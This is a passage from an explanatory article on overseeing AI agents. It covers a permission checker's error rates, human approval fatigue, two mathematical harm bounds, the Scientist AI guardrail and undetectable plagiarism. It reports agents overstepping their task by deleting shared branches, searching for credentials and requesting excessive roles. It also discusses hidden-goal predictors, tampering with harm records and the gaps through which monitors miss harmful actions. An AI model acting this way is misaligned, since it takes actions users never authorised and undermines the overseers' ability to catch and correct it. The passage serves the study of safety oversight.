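The checker can often recognize harm without judging the agent's work by comparing the user's request with the agent's next action. In a case that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on a project). The agent listed the branches on a shared server and issued a command to delete a group of them. The deletion was irreversible, and the user might have meant only the copies on their own machine. The checker can block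 the command for these reasons without knowing which branches contain good code.

In a similar case, an agent that couldn't log in to a service began searching the computer for other credentials. Another agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, tried to assign a role with full control over the account. Both agents went beyond their task, however competently they acted.

Zhu and Cai (2026) also distinguish competence from authority in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*. An agent may use a tool accurately without being authorized to use it.

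The checker also doesn't have to determine why the agent chose the action. Anthropic lists four possible reasons: the agent is too eager to help, misjudges what the action will affect, follows instructions planted by an attacker, or pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic hadn't seen the last of these in practice when it published the design. The checker blocks the action in every case. Christiano's oracle has to decide whether the agent made a bad decision given the information it had, which is harder.

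Programmers apply similar tests when they review requests themselves, and these tests don't require them to judge the quality of the agent's code. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 81 percent were more willing to approve an action with clear limits, and 67 percent were less willing if it didn't fit the task. About 62 percent would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

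The hard part is deciding what a user's request authorizes. Anthropic tells the checker to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. But in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger and wrongly classified the action as authorized. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the checker's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

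### Measured error rates

Anthropic measured the checker's false-alarm rate on 10,000 actions from its employees' real sessions. To measure the miss rate, it collected 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. Employees had refused some of these, and others were discovered later. Anthropic also generated 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

| | False alarms on real traffic | Misses among 52 real actions | Misses among 1,000 artificial attempts |
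|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also lets through some harmful actions that the first stage had caught. The false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent is about 40 actions out of 10,000. The 17 percent miss rate is much less certain because it comes from only 52 harmful actions, of which the checker missed about nine. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The 52 also include only harmful actions that someone or something noticed. If others escaped notice and the checker tends to miss them too, its real miss rate is higher.

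An independent test gave much worse results. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests with a clear aim but deliberately vague limits. The check missed most of the actions that exceeded those limits, and it raised false alarms far more often than in Anthropic's test. Ji and colleagues don't think their results contradict Anthropic's, because their requests were so different from ordinary traffic. The check's miss rate therefore depends heavily on how clearly users specify the task.

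Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the checker, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Apollo kept some of the attacks secret from Anthropic, and the improved checker caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed, so the improvement extended beyond the attacks Anthropic knew about.

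In a third test, which used planted instructions, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, or less than one in 720. The models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, so this test can't show how much protection auto mode adds.

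### The arithmetic of rare events

If harmful actions are rare enough, most flags are false alarms even when the false-alarm rate is low. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this point about programs that search computer records for signs of a break-in. Its example is a hypothetical small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them break-ins. A detector that catches every break-in and flags one in 100,000 harmless events raises about one false alarm a day, so two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it flags one in 1,000 harmless events instead, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2 percent of its alarms are real.

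The same arithmetic applies to coding agents. Suppose, for illustration, that agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and that the checker has a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent and a miss rate of 20 percent. The checker catches 8 of the 10 harmful actions but also flags about 4,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones, so only about 1 in 500 flagged actions is harmful.

In general, if *h* is the share of actions that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is

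*h*(1 − *m*) / [*h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*f*].

The next table shows what happens when one number in the illustration changes.

| Change | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Real flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 10 | 4,000 | 1 in 500 |
| The checker never misses | 10 of 10 | 4,000 | 1 in 400 |
| The false-alarm rate falls to 0.04% | 8 of 10 | 400 | 1 in 51 |
| 1,000 actions are harmful instead of 10 | 800 of 1,000 | 4,000 | 1 in 6 |

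Catching every harmful action would hardly change the share of flags that are real, but cutting false alarms by a factor of ten would raise it almost tenfold. For half of the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall 500-fold, from 0.4 percent to about 1 in 125,000. The check in the original illustration is still useful because it reduces the number of harmful actions that go ahead from 10 to 2.

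In the illustration, 99.8 percent of the flags are false, which is mainly a problem for the people who review them. At 30 seconds per flag, a person would need about 33 hours to review all 4,008 and find the 8 real ones, and would probably stop paying attention long before the end. The journal version of Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* cites research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. The research suggests that most operators have completely lost faith in an alarm system by the time half of its alarms are false.

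Auto mode reduces this problem by sending most flags back to the agent instead of to a person. If false alarms were independent, the chance of three harmless actions in a row all being flagged would be about 1 in 16 million (0.004³). But an agent that needs a particular command may trigger the same false alarm repeatedly, so needless calls to the user will be more common than that.

False alarms also make it harder to tell from the number of blocks whether a checker is useful. Anthropic reports that about 10 percent of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block, and treats this as evidence that auto mode is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Without knowing how long the sessions were or what the checker blocked, we can't tell whether any of the blocks prevented harm.

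### How people review agents' requests

When an agent asks permission for every action, the user faces an even more extreme version of the same problem. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.999 percent of the illustration's 1,000,000 actions if only 10 were harmful. Anthropic's approval rates, 93 percent in the original post and 97 percent in August, therefore don't prove that users are careless. Researchers can find out whether people notice dangerous requests only by showing them some.

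Anthropic studied permission checks with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent. The testers rejected only six commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked only slightly, from 937 to 943.

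The testers also got worse during a session, rejecting about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on but only about 5 percent after seeing 50 or more requests. The checker's results didn't change with the length of the session.

This is strong evidence of fatigue, though it comes from the company that makes the product. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the 89 percent figure may not apply to the vaguer cases that are difficult for auto mode. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users had chosen their own modes, so differences in their work may explain some of the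 gap.

People did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages and spending money, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set rules in advance for whether the agent should go ahead, ask first or never act in each of four categories, such as deleting things.

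The people who set rules blocked about 40 percent of the actions that went too far. The automated reviewer blocked 14.5 percentage points more than they did, and the people who approved each action separately blocked 20 points more, or roughly 60 percent. That is much better than the 13.6 percent in Anthropic's study. One likely reason is that more than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment went too far, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command per session. The tasks and participants also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of how rare the dangerous actions were.

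The rules failed largely because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 they set, which left most decisions until later. People often said yes when the agent asked, and they had approved 133 of the 148 actions in this group that went ahead despite exceeding the task. Yan counts these as failures because they went beyond the original request, but a user's approval arguably makes an action authorized. A checker needs a rule for whether approval counts as authorization, because the same action may be harmful by one standard and acceptable by the other.

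Two surveys of programmers suggest that the fatigue also occurs outside experiments. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48 percent of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 21 percent said they approved them by default, and 34 percent said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the respondents may be less careful than they reported.

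Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. These developers check the code, but a harmful command may leave no trace in it. Only 20 percent of the respondents kept or checked a record of their agents' actions.

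Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the rest. A difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much the developers used agents. The survey gives little reason to think that warnings alone would solve the problem, though it can't show that awareness causes carelessness.

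Approval requests are often uninformative. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request hadn't shown what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains, so even an attentive reviewer can't detect harm from the request alone.

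Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that fatigue is not the only problem, because people who rely on automation for a long time also lose some of the skill and attention they need to supervise it. They recommend making reviewers pause to think at important moments, rotating people through the job, and having them practice to maintain their skills. Their position paper draws partly on research into other kinds of automation, so these remedies still need testing on coding agents.

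Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though people in a study caught only about one dangerous command in seven. Someone who reviews a single important change can give it much more attention than someone who has already seen 50 routine requests. Users seem more engaged when Claude Code presents a whole plan, since they reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of permission requests. But they may reject a plan because it is a poor way to do the job, so the difference doesn't prove that people are better at spotting danger in plans.

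## Two mathematical bounds on harm that do not rank outputs by quality

Auto mode's error rates come from tests, and they were much worse when requests were vaguer. A developer might prefer a mathematical guarantee that harm stays below some limit whatever the requests are. Two proposals offer such a guarantee under certain assumptions, without requiring the overseer to rank outputs by quality. Calibrated Collective Oversight makes a system more cautious each time it causes harm. The Bayesian harm bound estimates the risk of an action before the system takes it.

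### Calibrated Collective Oversight

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) consider an AI agent that repeatedly chooses among a few actions, one of which is always a cautious default. The agent gives each action a score *U* based on its own preferences. Earlier sections used *U* for an action's true value, but here it is only the agent's opinion, which may be mistaken or badly motivated.

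Several overseers also score every action. They can be weaker language models, simple programs or anything else that produces a number. The method then works as follows:

1. For each overseer, take the difference between its score for the action and its score for the default, ignoring the sign.
2. Add up these differences to get the action's penalty, Δ.
3. Take the action with the highest *U* − λΔ, and choose the default in a tie.
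4. Observe how much harm the action caused, on a scale from 0 to 1, and raise or lower λ accordingly.

λ (lambda) sets how cautious the system is. Suppose action X scores highest for the agent, but the overseers find it quite different from the default. The table shows *U* − λΔ for three values of λ.

| Action | *U* | Δ | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 3 | **7** | 1 | −11 |
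| Y | 6 | 1 | 5 | **3** | −1 |
| Default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The agent chooses X when λ is below 2, Y when it is between 2 and 6, and the default when it is 6 or above. The agent's own scores alone determine how acceptable actions rank, so the overseers never have to say which is best.

### Why the overseers need not agree

Suppose one overseer scores the default 5 and an action 8, while another scores the default 5 and the same action 2. Averaging their scores would give the action a 5, the same as the default, and hide their disagreement about whether the action is good. The penalty instead adds each score's distance from the default, 3 and 3, to get 6, because both overseers consider the action very different from the default.

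The drawback is that unusually high ratings add as much to the penalty as unusually low ones. If both overseers gave the action an 8, its penalty would also be 6. The penalty measures how unusual an action looks rather than how harmful it is, so a cautious system will reject some excellent actions along with the dangerous ones. The practice of penalizing changes in both directions comes from an older method, attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing its ability to pursue a range of other goals. That method counts gains as well as losses so that the agent has no reason to protect or manipulate particular abilities.

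At least one overseer has to score a harmful action differently from the default. Otherwise the action's penalty is zero and no value of λ will stop it. Overman and Bayati show that the system is safe whenever λ is at least *B*/κ, where *B* is the most by which the agent ever prefers an action to the default and κ (kappa) is the smallest penalty that any harmful action receives. If *B* is 10 and κ is 2, a λ of 5 is enough. If κ is only 0.01, λ has to be 1,000, and at that level the agent will also choose the default over almost any useful action that looks slightly unusual.

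### How the guarantee works

After each action, the system changes λ by

η(ℓ − α),

where ℓ is the harm just observed, α is the average harm the user is willing to accept, and η sets the size of the steps. With α at 5 percent and η at 0.1, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful action, so λ holds steady when one action in 20 is harmful, which is the target.

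Write λ₀ for the starting value and Λ for the value from which the default always wins, which would be 6 if every choice looked like the one in the example. Overman and Bayati prove that after *n* actions the average harm is at most

α + [(Λ − λ₀)/η + 1] / *n*.

Adding up all the changes to λ shows that the average harm equals α plus the total change in λ divided by η*n*. λ can't rise far above Λ, because once it reaches Λ the system always takes the default, which does no harm, and λ falls. This limits the total change in λ, so the amount added to α becomes negligible as *n* grows.

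With the numbers above and a starting value of 0, the guarantee looks like this when each action is either harmless or fully harmful:

| Actions taken | Bound on the average harm | Harmful actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66% | 66 |
| 1,000 | 11.1% | 111 |
| 10,000 | 5.6% | 561 |
| 100,000 | 5.1% | 5,061 |

The bound always allows 61 harmful actions on top of the 5 percent. Overman and Bayati construct a case showing that these extra actions can actually happen early on. An agent prefers a harmful action to the default by 6 points, and the action's penalty is 1. With the step size and target used here, the system takes the harmful action 64 times in a row before λ passes 6. Starting with a higher λ prevents most of this, but the user then has to know roughly how high to set it.

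The guarantee holds whatever situations arise, even if an adversary picks them. It assumes that the default never causes harm, that every other action gets a penalty above zero, that there are finitely many possible situations and actions, and that after each action the system learns how much harm that action did.

### Results on text games

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, played the games. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, oversaw it, with one copy each for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The system played two games ten times each at every setting, for 100 moves each time. Overman and Bayati counted only avoidable violations, meaning those beyond the least harmful choice available.

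| Setting | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 35.0 | 0.0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates came close to the targets in both games. Overman and Bayati attribute the slight overshoot at the 5 percent target to the short games, since 100 moves leave little time for the early excess to fade. The 15 percent target did not reduce reward in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, but even that loose target reduced it by about a fifth in *Pendragon Rising*. In a separate coding experiment, the rate of harmful outcomes also stayed near the chosen targets, but fewer tasks were solved.

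These results show that adjusting λ can steer the harm rate toward a target. They provide less evidence about whether weak overseers can recognize harm. In separate calls, Sonnet counted the violations in every available choice, and the choice with the fewest was the default. The system therefore always had a harmless option available, chosen by the same measure that later graded it, and few real tasks come with such a default.

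### Learning from harm already done

While nothing goes wrong, λ falls a little after every action until the agent again takes the actions it prefers, including any harmful ones. The system can therefore cause harm up to the target level.

A simulation by Overman and Bayati illustrates this. An agent crosses a grid of cells inhabited by animals, which are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter, and it does harm by entering an occupied cell. They compared the adjustable λ with a fixed one over 70 steps. The adjustable version harmed fewer animals in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19), when it became less restrictive and the agent explored nearly twice as many cells. Over longer runs with about the same rate of harm, the adjustable version earned more reward (70 against 62), which makes it a sensible choice if that harm is tolerable.

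The method is unsuitable for dealing with catastrophes. A target of 5 percent permits about 50,000 harmful actions in a million. Setting the target to zero helps, because λ then never falls and total harm is capped, but the cap in the example is still 61 harmful actions. The harm scale also stops at 1, so if a minor breach of the rules counts as 1, the loss of a company's entire records can't count for more. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should be used alongside separate monitoring for them. Their bound, like Christiano's for low-stakes decisions, is useful only when people can survive each mistake and learn from it.

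People also have to recognize the harm afterwards. The bound applies only to observed harm, so if reviewers notice half of the harmful actions, a target of 5 percent allows a true rate of 10 percent. If they notice one in ten, it allows 50 percent. Overman and Bayati show that random errors in observing harm average out over time, while a consistent error can shift the true rate permanently. Late reports are less of a problem mathematically, because if news of each harm arrives at most *d* actions late, the bound grows by only *d*/*n*. But if the news takes a year and the agent acts a thousand times a day, *d* is 365,000, and *n* must be much larger than that for the increase to be small.

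### A committee of theories

A safeguard against catastrophe has to estimate the danger before anything goes wrong. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) introduces its approach with a committee of wise people. Each member has a different theory of how the world works, and all the theories fit the available data equally well. Exactly one is right, but nobody knows which. The member who is right could be outvoted on whether an action is dangerous, but if the committee adopts the highest risk that any member predicts, its estimate can't be lower than the true risk.

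Real theories are not equally plausible, so the method weighs them using Bayes' rule. Each theory starts with a *prior weight*, its plausibility before any data. It gains plausibility when it predicts the observations better than its rivals do, and loses plausibility when it predicts them worse. Suppose three theories remain:

| Theory | Plausibility | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
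| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 5% |
| C | 10% | 60% |

The average prediction, weighted by plausibility, is 8.1 percent. The cautious estimate is 60 percent. If theory C is true, the average understates the danger by a factor of more than seven.

The overseer can't take every conceivable theory into account, though, because some far-fetched theory will predict disaster from any action. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues therefore use a cutoff, β (beta). They rank the theories by plausibility and keep a theory if its plausibility is at least a fraction β of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. Theory B holds 30 of the top 90 points, or a third, and theory C holds 10 of 100, or a tenth. With β at 0.2, the overseer keeps A and B and estimates the risk at 5 percent. Lowering β to 0.05 adds C and raises the estimate to 60 percent.

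Each theory predicts only how likely the action is to lead to harm, not how useful it is. The overseer rejects the action if the highest prediction from any surviving theory is above a threshold.

### What the Bayesian bound guarantees

Let *w* be the prior weight of the true theory and δ the chance of failure the user will accept. If β is less than δ*w*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest prediction among the surviving theories is never below the true probability of harm for any action.

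The proof depends on how far the true theory's plausibility can fall. Misleading data can lower it for a while, but Bengio, Cohen and colleagues show that the chance of it ever dropping below δ*w* is at most δ. They compare 1 divided by this plausibility to the price of a stock that never rises on average. If the stock had more than a 5 percent chance of growing twentyfold, an investor could buy it, wait for the rise and make an expected profit, which contradicts the assumption that the price never rises on average. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's plausibility stays above β. Since all the plausibilities add up to 1, the cutoff then never excludes the true theory.

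This guarantee requires a lot of caution. If the true theory has a prior weight of one in 1,000 and the user accepts a 5 percent chance of failure, β must be below one in 20,000. A theory that almost all the evidence counts against can then block an action. A theory detailed enough to describe the real world would probably have a much smaller prior weight, so β would have to be even smaller.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also prove a result that needs no cutoff, for data that are independent samples from a fixed source. After enough observations, the overseer can pick the theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm (theory C in the example), and that theory's prediction of harm will be at least as high as the truth. But the result doesn't specify how many observations are enough. Also, an agent's actions change the data it will see next, so its observations aren't independent.

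Both results assume that the true theory is on the list. If it isn't, even the highest probability of harm that any listed theory assigns may be too low.

The method handles one problem that would defeat Calibrated Collective Oversight. Suppose one theory is "the record shows harm when harm has occurred" and another is "the record shows harm when someone has recorded it". As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, so a system that learns only from observed losses has no basis for distinguishing them. But when β is small enough, both theories very probably survive the cutoff. If tampering with the records counts as harmful under the first theory, the overseer can reject the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the false records would count as evidence against the true theory.

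### The exploding slot machine

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tried several such guardrails on a small simulated problem. An agent faces a machine with ten levers and can pull one lever at each of up to 25 steps. Each lever gives a random reward around an average that the agent has to learn. If a single reward exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. The agent's goal of high rewards therefore conflicts with safety, much as a company's pursuit of profit can.

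The experiment consisted of 10,000 games for each setting. With β near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With β near one, it rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that used the average prediction, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse. The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that the cautious method improves on averaging at settings where the agent can still do useful work.

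The researchers also checked how often the estimate was at least as high as the true risk. With a large β, this happened much more often than the theory guarantees. But for actions with a true 50 percent chance of causing an explosion, the estimate was usually too low. The good overall figure came from less dangerous actions, where overestimates matter least. An overseer should test a risk estimator separately on dangerous actions.

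Even a perfect estimator needs a strict threshold. One guardrail in the experiment used the true probabilities, but it still allowed frequent explosions when its threshold was 10 percent. A 10 percent risk at each of 25 steps gives about a 93 percent chance of an explosion.

The simulation had only 1,024 possible theories, so a computer could check them all. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list what a practical version would still need, including a way to estimate the plausibility of theories too numerous to examine, a quick way to find the most worrying plausible one, and a way to turn a written description of harm into an event that can be given a probability. They also ask how to limit needless caution, how to work with partial theories, and how to keep an agent from learning to find loopholes in an imperfect risk estimator.

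### The Scientist AI guardrail

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build a predictor, called Scientist AI, that could do this for real systems. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, its immediate goal is a guardrail that could be attached to existing models.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true, given everything in its training data. The data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this with chatbot training, which teaches chatbots to please their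 users and so to choose answers for their effects.

To use the predictor as a guardrail, the developers describe a harmful event *H* in ordinary language. The guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability *p* of *H* if the system takes an action and if it doesn't. It then converts both probabilities to *log-odds*, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and blocks the action if taking it raises the log-odds by more than a set amount.

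This scale is sensitive to small risks. Raising the chance of a disaster from one in a million to two in a million increases the log-odds by 0.69, while raising it from 50 to 60 percent increases them by only 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would block the first action and allow the second. To avoid reacting to negligible risks, the definition treats all probabilities below a small floor as equal, but the developers have to choose the floor and the threshold with such cases in mind.

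The rule is also less cautious than the committee's, because it uses the predictor's overall probability, which averages over theories, rather than the highest probability given by any plausible theory. In the example with three theories, it would use 8.1 percent instead of 60 percent. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues rely on a conservative threshold to allow for errors in the estimate.

Their main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a predictor with hidden goals of its own which understates harm to get its way. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than an acceptable total. They prove that

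probability of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

All the predictors that training could start from can be grouped by how well they fit the training data. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If *R* is one in a trillion and *C* is a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion.

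The inequality is simple, and the safety case depends on both *R* and *C* being small. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers, which few predictors would give by chance. They argue that *C* is small because training gives no reward for the consequences of an answer, so training does not favor the dangerous predictors. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured either number for a real system.

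The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes. It measures danger by the best estimate that the data support, not by what would actually happen, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognize the relevant hazards. For an overseer, this matters as much as honesty, because an honest predictor whose data contain no trace of a certain kind of danger will predict that there is none.

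Much of the system also remains to be built. The paper lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts but gives no complete algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the work as a formal case resting on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. In late July, LawZero (2026) announced that it will use computing resources donated by the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale.

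### What the guarantees assume about the fallback

Every guarantee in this section depends on having a safe default action. In Calibrated Collective Oversight, raising λ pushes the system toward the default. If the default does some harm, but less on average than the target α, the underlying theory still works. If it does more, λ rises without limit, the system takes the default every time, and the harm rate stays above the target. For a system that controls a patient's insulin pump, doing nothing could be a default that causes more harm than the target allows.

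The slot machine experiment had a perfect fallback, because the game ended when the guardrail rejected every lever. Outside a simulation, doing nothing can also cause harm. A rule that rejects any action with more than a 1 percent chance of harm doesn't settle what to do when inaction has a 5 percent chance.

The Scientist AI guardrail avoids this deadlock by comparing each action with holding back. But if holding back is very dangerous, an equally dangerous action adds nothing to the log-odds, so the guardrail allows it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues therefore assume that holding back is the conservative choice, and say that cases where it carries risk need separate analysis. An agent that acts in the world would need a cautious default action, as ground-collision avoidance needed a maneuver.

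Harm can also build up unnoticed, as with the postponed pipe repairs. Twenty actions that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.1 would all pass a threshold of 0.5, but together they could raise the log-odds by 2, increasing a 1 percent risk to about 7 percent. The safety case therefore sets a separate limit on the total and assumes that even a perfect predictor behind the guardrail would stay within that limit.

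### When the harm lies far in the future

Suppose an AI system recommends letting a country's boats catch 40,000 tons of fish each year. If that limit is too high, the fish population will collapse in about ten years. No one can tell from the number alone whether it is harmful, and a person watching the boats would see only a good catch.

Calibrated Collective Oversight would detect the collapse only after it had happened. Its overseers might penalize a 40,000-ton limit for being far from last year's, but they would penalize a large cut just as much. The country also has only one fish population to lose, and ten yearly decisions are far too few for the average to settle.

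The Bayesian bound could help in advance, but only with theories of how fish populations grow. Suppose three theories are plausible, and they predict a collapse at catches above 60,000, 45,000 and 20,000 tons. If one of them is true, an overseer who doesn't know which can still prevent a collapse by allowing at most 20,000 tons. If the true limit is 60,000, two-thirds of the safe catch goes unused, so the overseer's ignorance leads to false alarms instead of misses. To allow more fishing safely, the overseer has to find out which theory is right, and someone choosing the best catch limit would need much the same knowledge.

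The detector still has an easier job than an evaluator in one way, because it only has to predict a collapse and doesn't need to know the price of fish or how to weigh jobs against cheap food. But this helps little when the difficulty is in predicting consequences rather than valuing them. A predictor that can estimate the chance of any harm described in ordinary language could also estimate the chance that a plan will make money, finish on time or please its users, which is most of what an evaluator needs to do.

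*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) makes a related objection. It notes that Bengio's group accepts that a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees, and the objection is that this leaves unclear why anyone would then use the untrusted system. One possible answer is that a predictor only answers questions, so something else still has to propose the actions to ask about.

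## The plagiarized essay: a narrow wrong that the overseer cannot see

Overfishing is hard to detect in advance because nobody knows exactly what the fish will do. With plagiarism, the wrong is complete before the overseer starts reading, and the AI system may know all about it, but the overseer still can't see it. Paul Christiano used plagiarism in 2016 to show why an overseer needs to know what the agent knows.

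### One book among ten thousand

Suppose an agent has a library of 10,000 books and has to write an original essay on Shakespeare. It takes its argument from one of the books, changes the wording and gives no credit. The overseer has time to read only ten books, chosen at random. The chance of picking the copied book is 10 in 10,000, so the overseer would miss the plagiarism 99.9 percent of the time.

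Christiano also gave an example with pictures. An agent can make a derivative picture after looking at one existing picture, but an overseer who wants to be sure a picture is original has to consider every existing picture. The overseer who can read only a small part of a library comes from a retelling by William Saunders, who also worked on the Atari experiment.

The overseer can define plagiarism without judging whether the essay is good, and almost anyone could recognize the copying with both texts side by side. But even an overseer that writes better essays than the agent may miss the copying, because it needs to know which book the agent used and can't learn that from the essay. Defining the harm narrowly therefore helps little when only the AI system has the evidence.

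### Getting the evidence to the overseer

The simplest remedy is to record which books the agent opens. If it opened ten, the overseer can read those ten instead of a random selection. A reply in the online discussion of *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* recommends this wherever a reliable record exists. But the record includes only the books the agent opened. As Christiano pointed out, an agent may have memorized a work during training and can then copy it without opening anything.

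The overseer can also search the library by computer. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research competition that tested this. The organizers had language models write 200 fake scientific articles, each combining two to four real ones, and asked competitors to find the sources among 100,000 papers. The best system searched separately for each sentence of the fake article. On average, it placed 85 percent of the sources in its first ten results and 96 percent in its first hundred. Ten papers picked at random would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of including any given source.

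That is far better than random reading, but the test favored the searchers in some ways. The library contained every source, and the organizers preferred fake articles that still had recoverable traces of their sources. Every article was also plagiarized, so the test did not measure a false-alarm rate. The system would return ten papers for an original article too, and someone would still have to decide whether the resemblance amounted to plagiarism.

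People who already know the literature can do some of this work from memory. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to presume that 50 AI-written research papers and proposals were plagiarized and to look for the sources. In 12 of the 50, or 24 percent, the experts found a method that was copied outright or borrowed in large part without credit, and the researchers who wrote the original work confirmed it. The share rises to 36 percent if cases where those researchers couldn't be reached are included. Most of the proposals came from a system with its own plagiarism check, which discarded only about 1 percent of what it examined.

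In an earlier experiment by Si and colleagues, experts who weren't looking for plagiarism rated AI-written proposals as more novel than human ones. Si and colleagues published four of their AI-written proposals as examples, and two were among the 12 confirmed cases. This suggests that a reviewer who looks for one particular wrong can catch what a reviewer of overall quality misses. The experts who looked for plagiarism could find it because they chose topics they knew well, so they already knew some of the earlier work.

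The experts also raised false alarms. The published scores imply that the original researchers commented on 18 of the accusations and that six of these were then lowered to a score below the line for plagiarism. That line is less sharp than the Shakespeare example suggests, because another 16 of the 50 documents got the next score down, for a "decent similarity" to existing methods without an exact match. Gupta and Pruthi had no human-written documents for comparison, so their results can't show whether AI systems plagiarize more than people do.

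### The partial Sudoku and the hidden message

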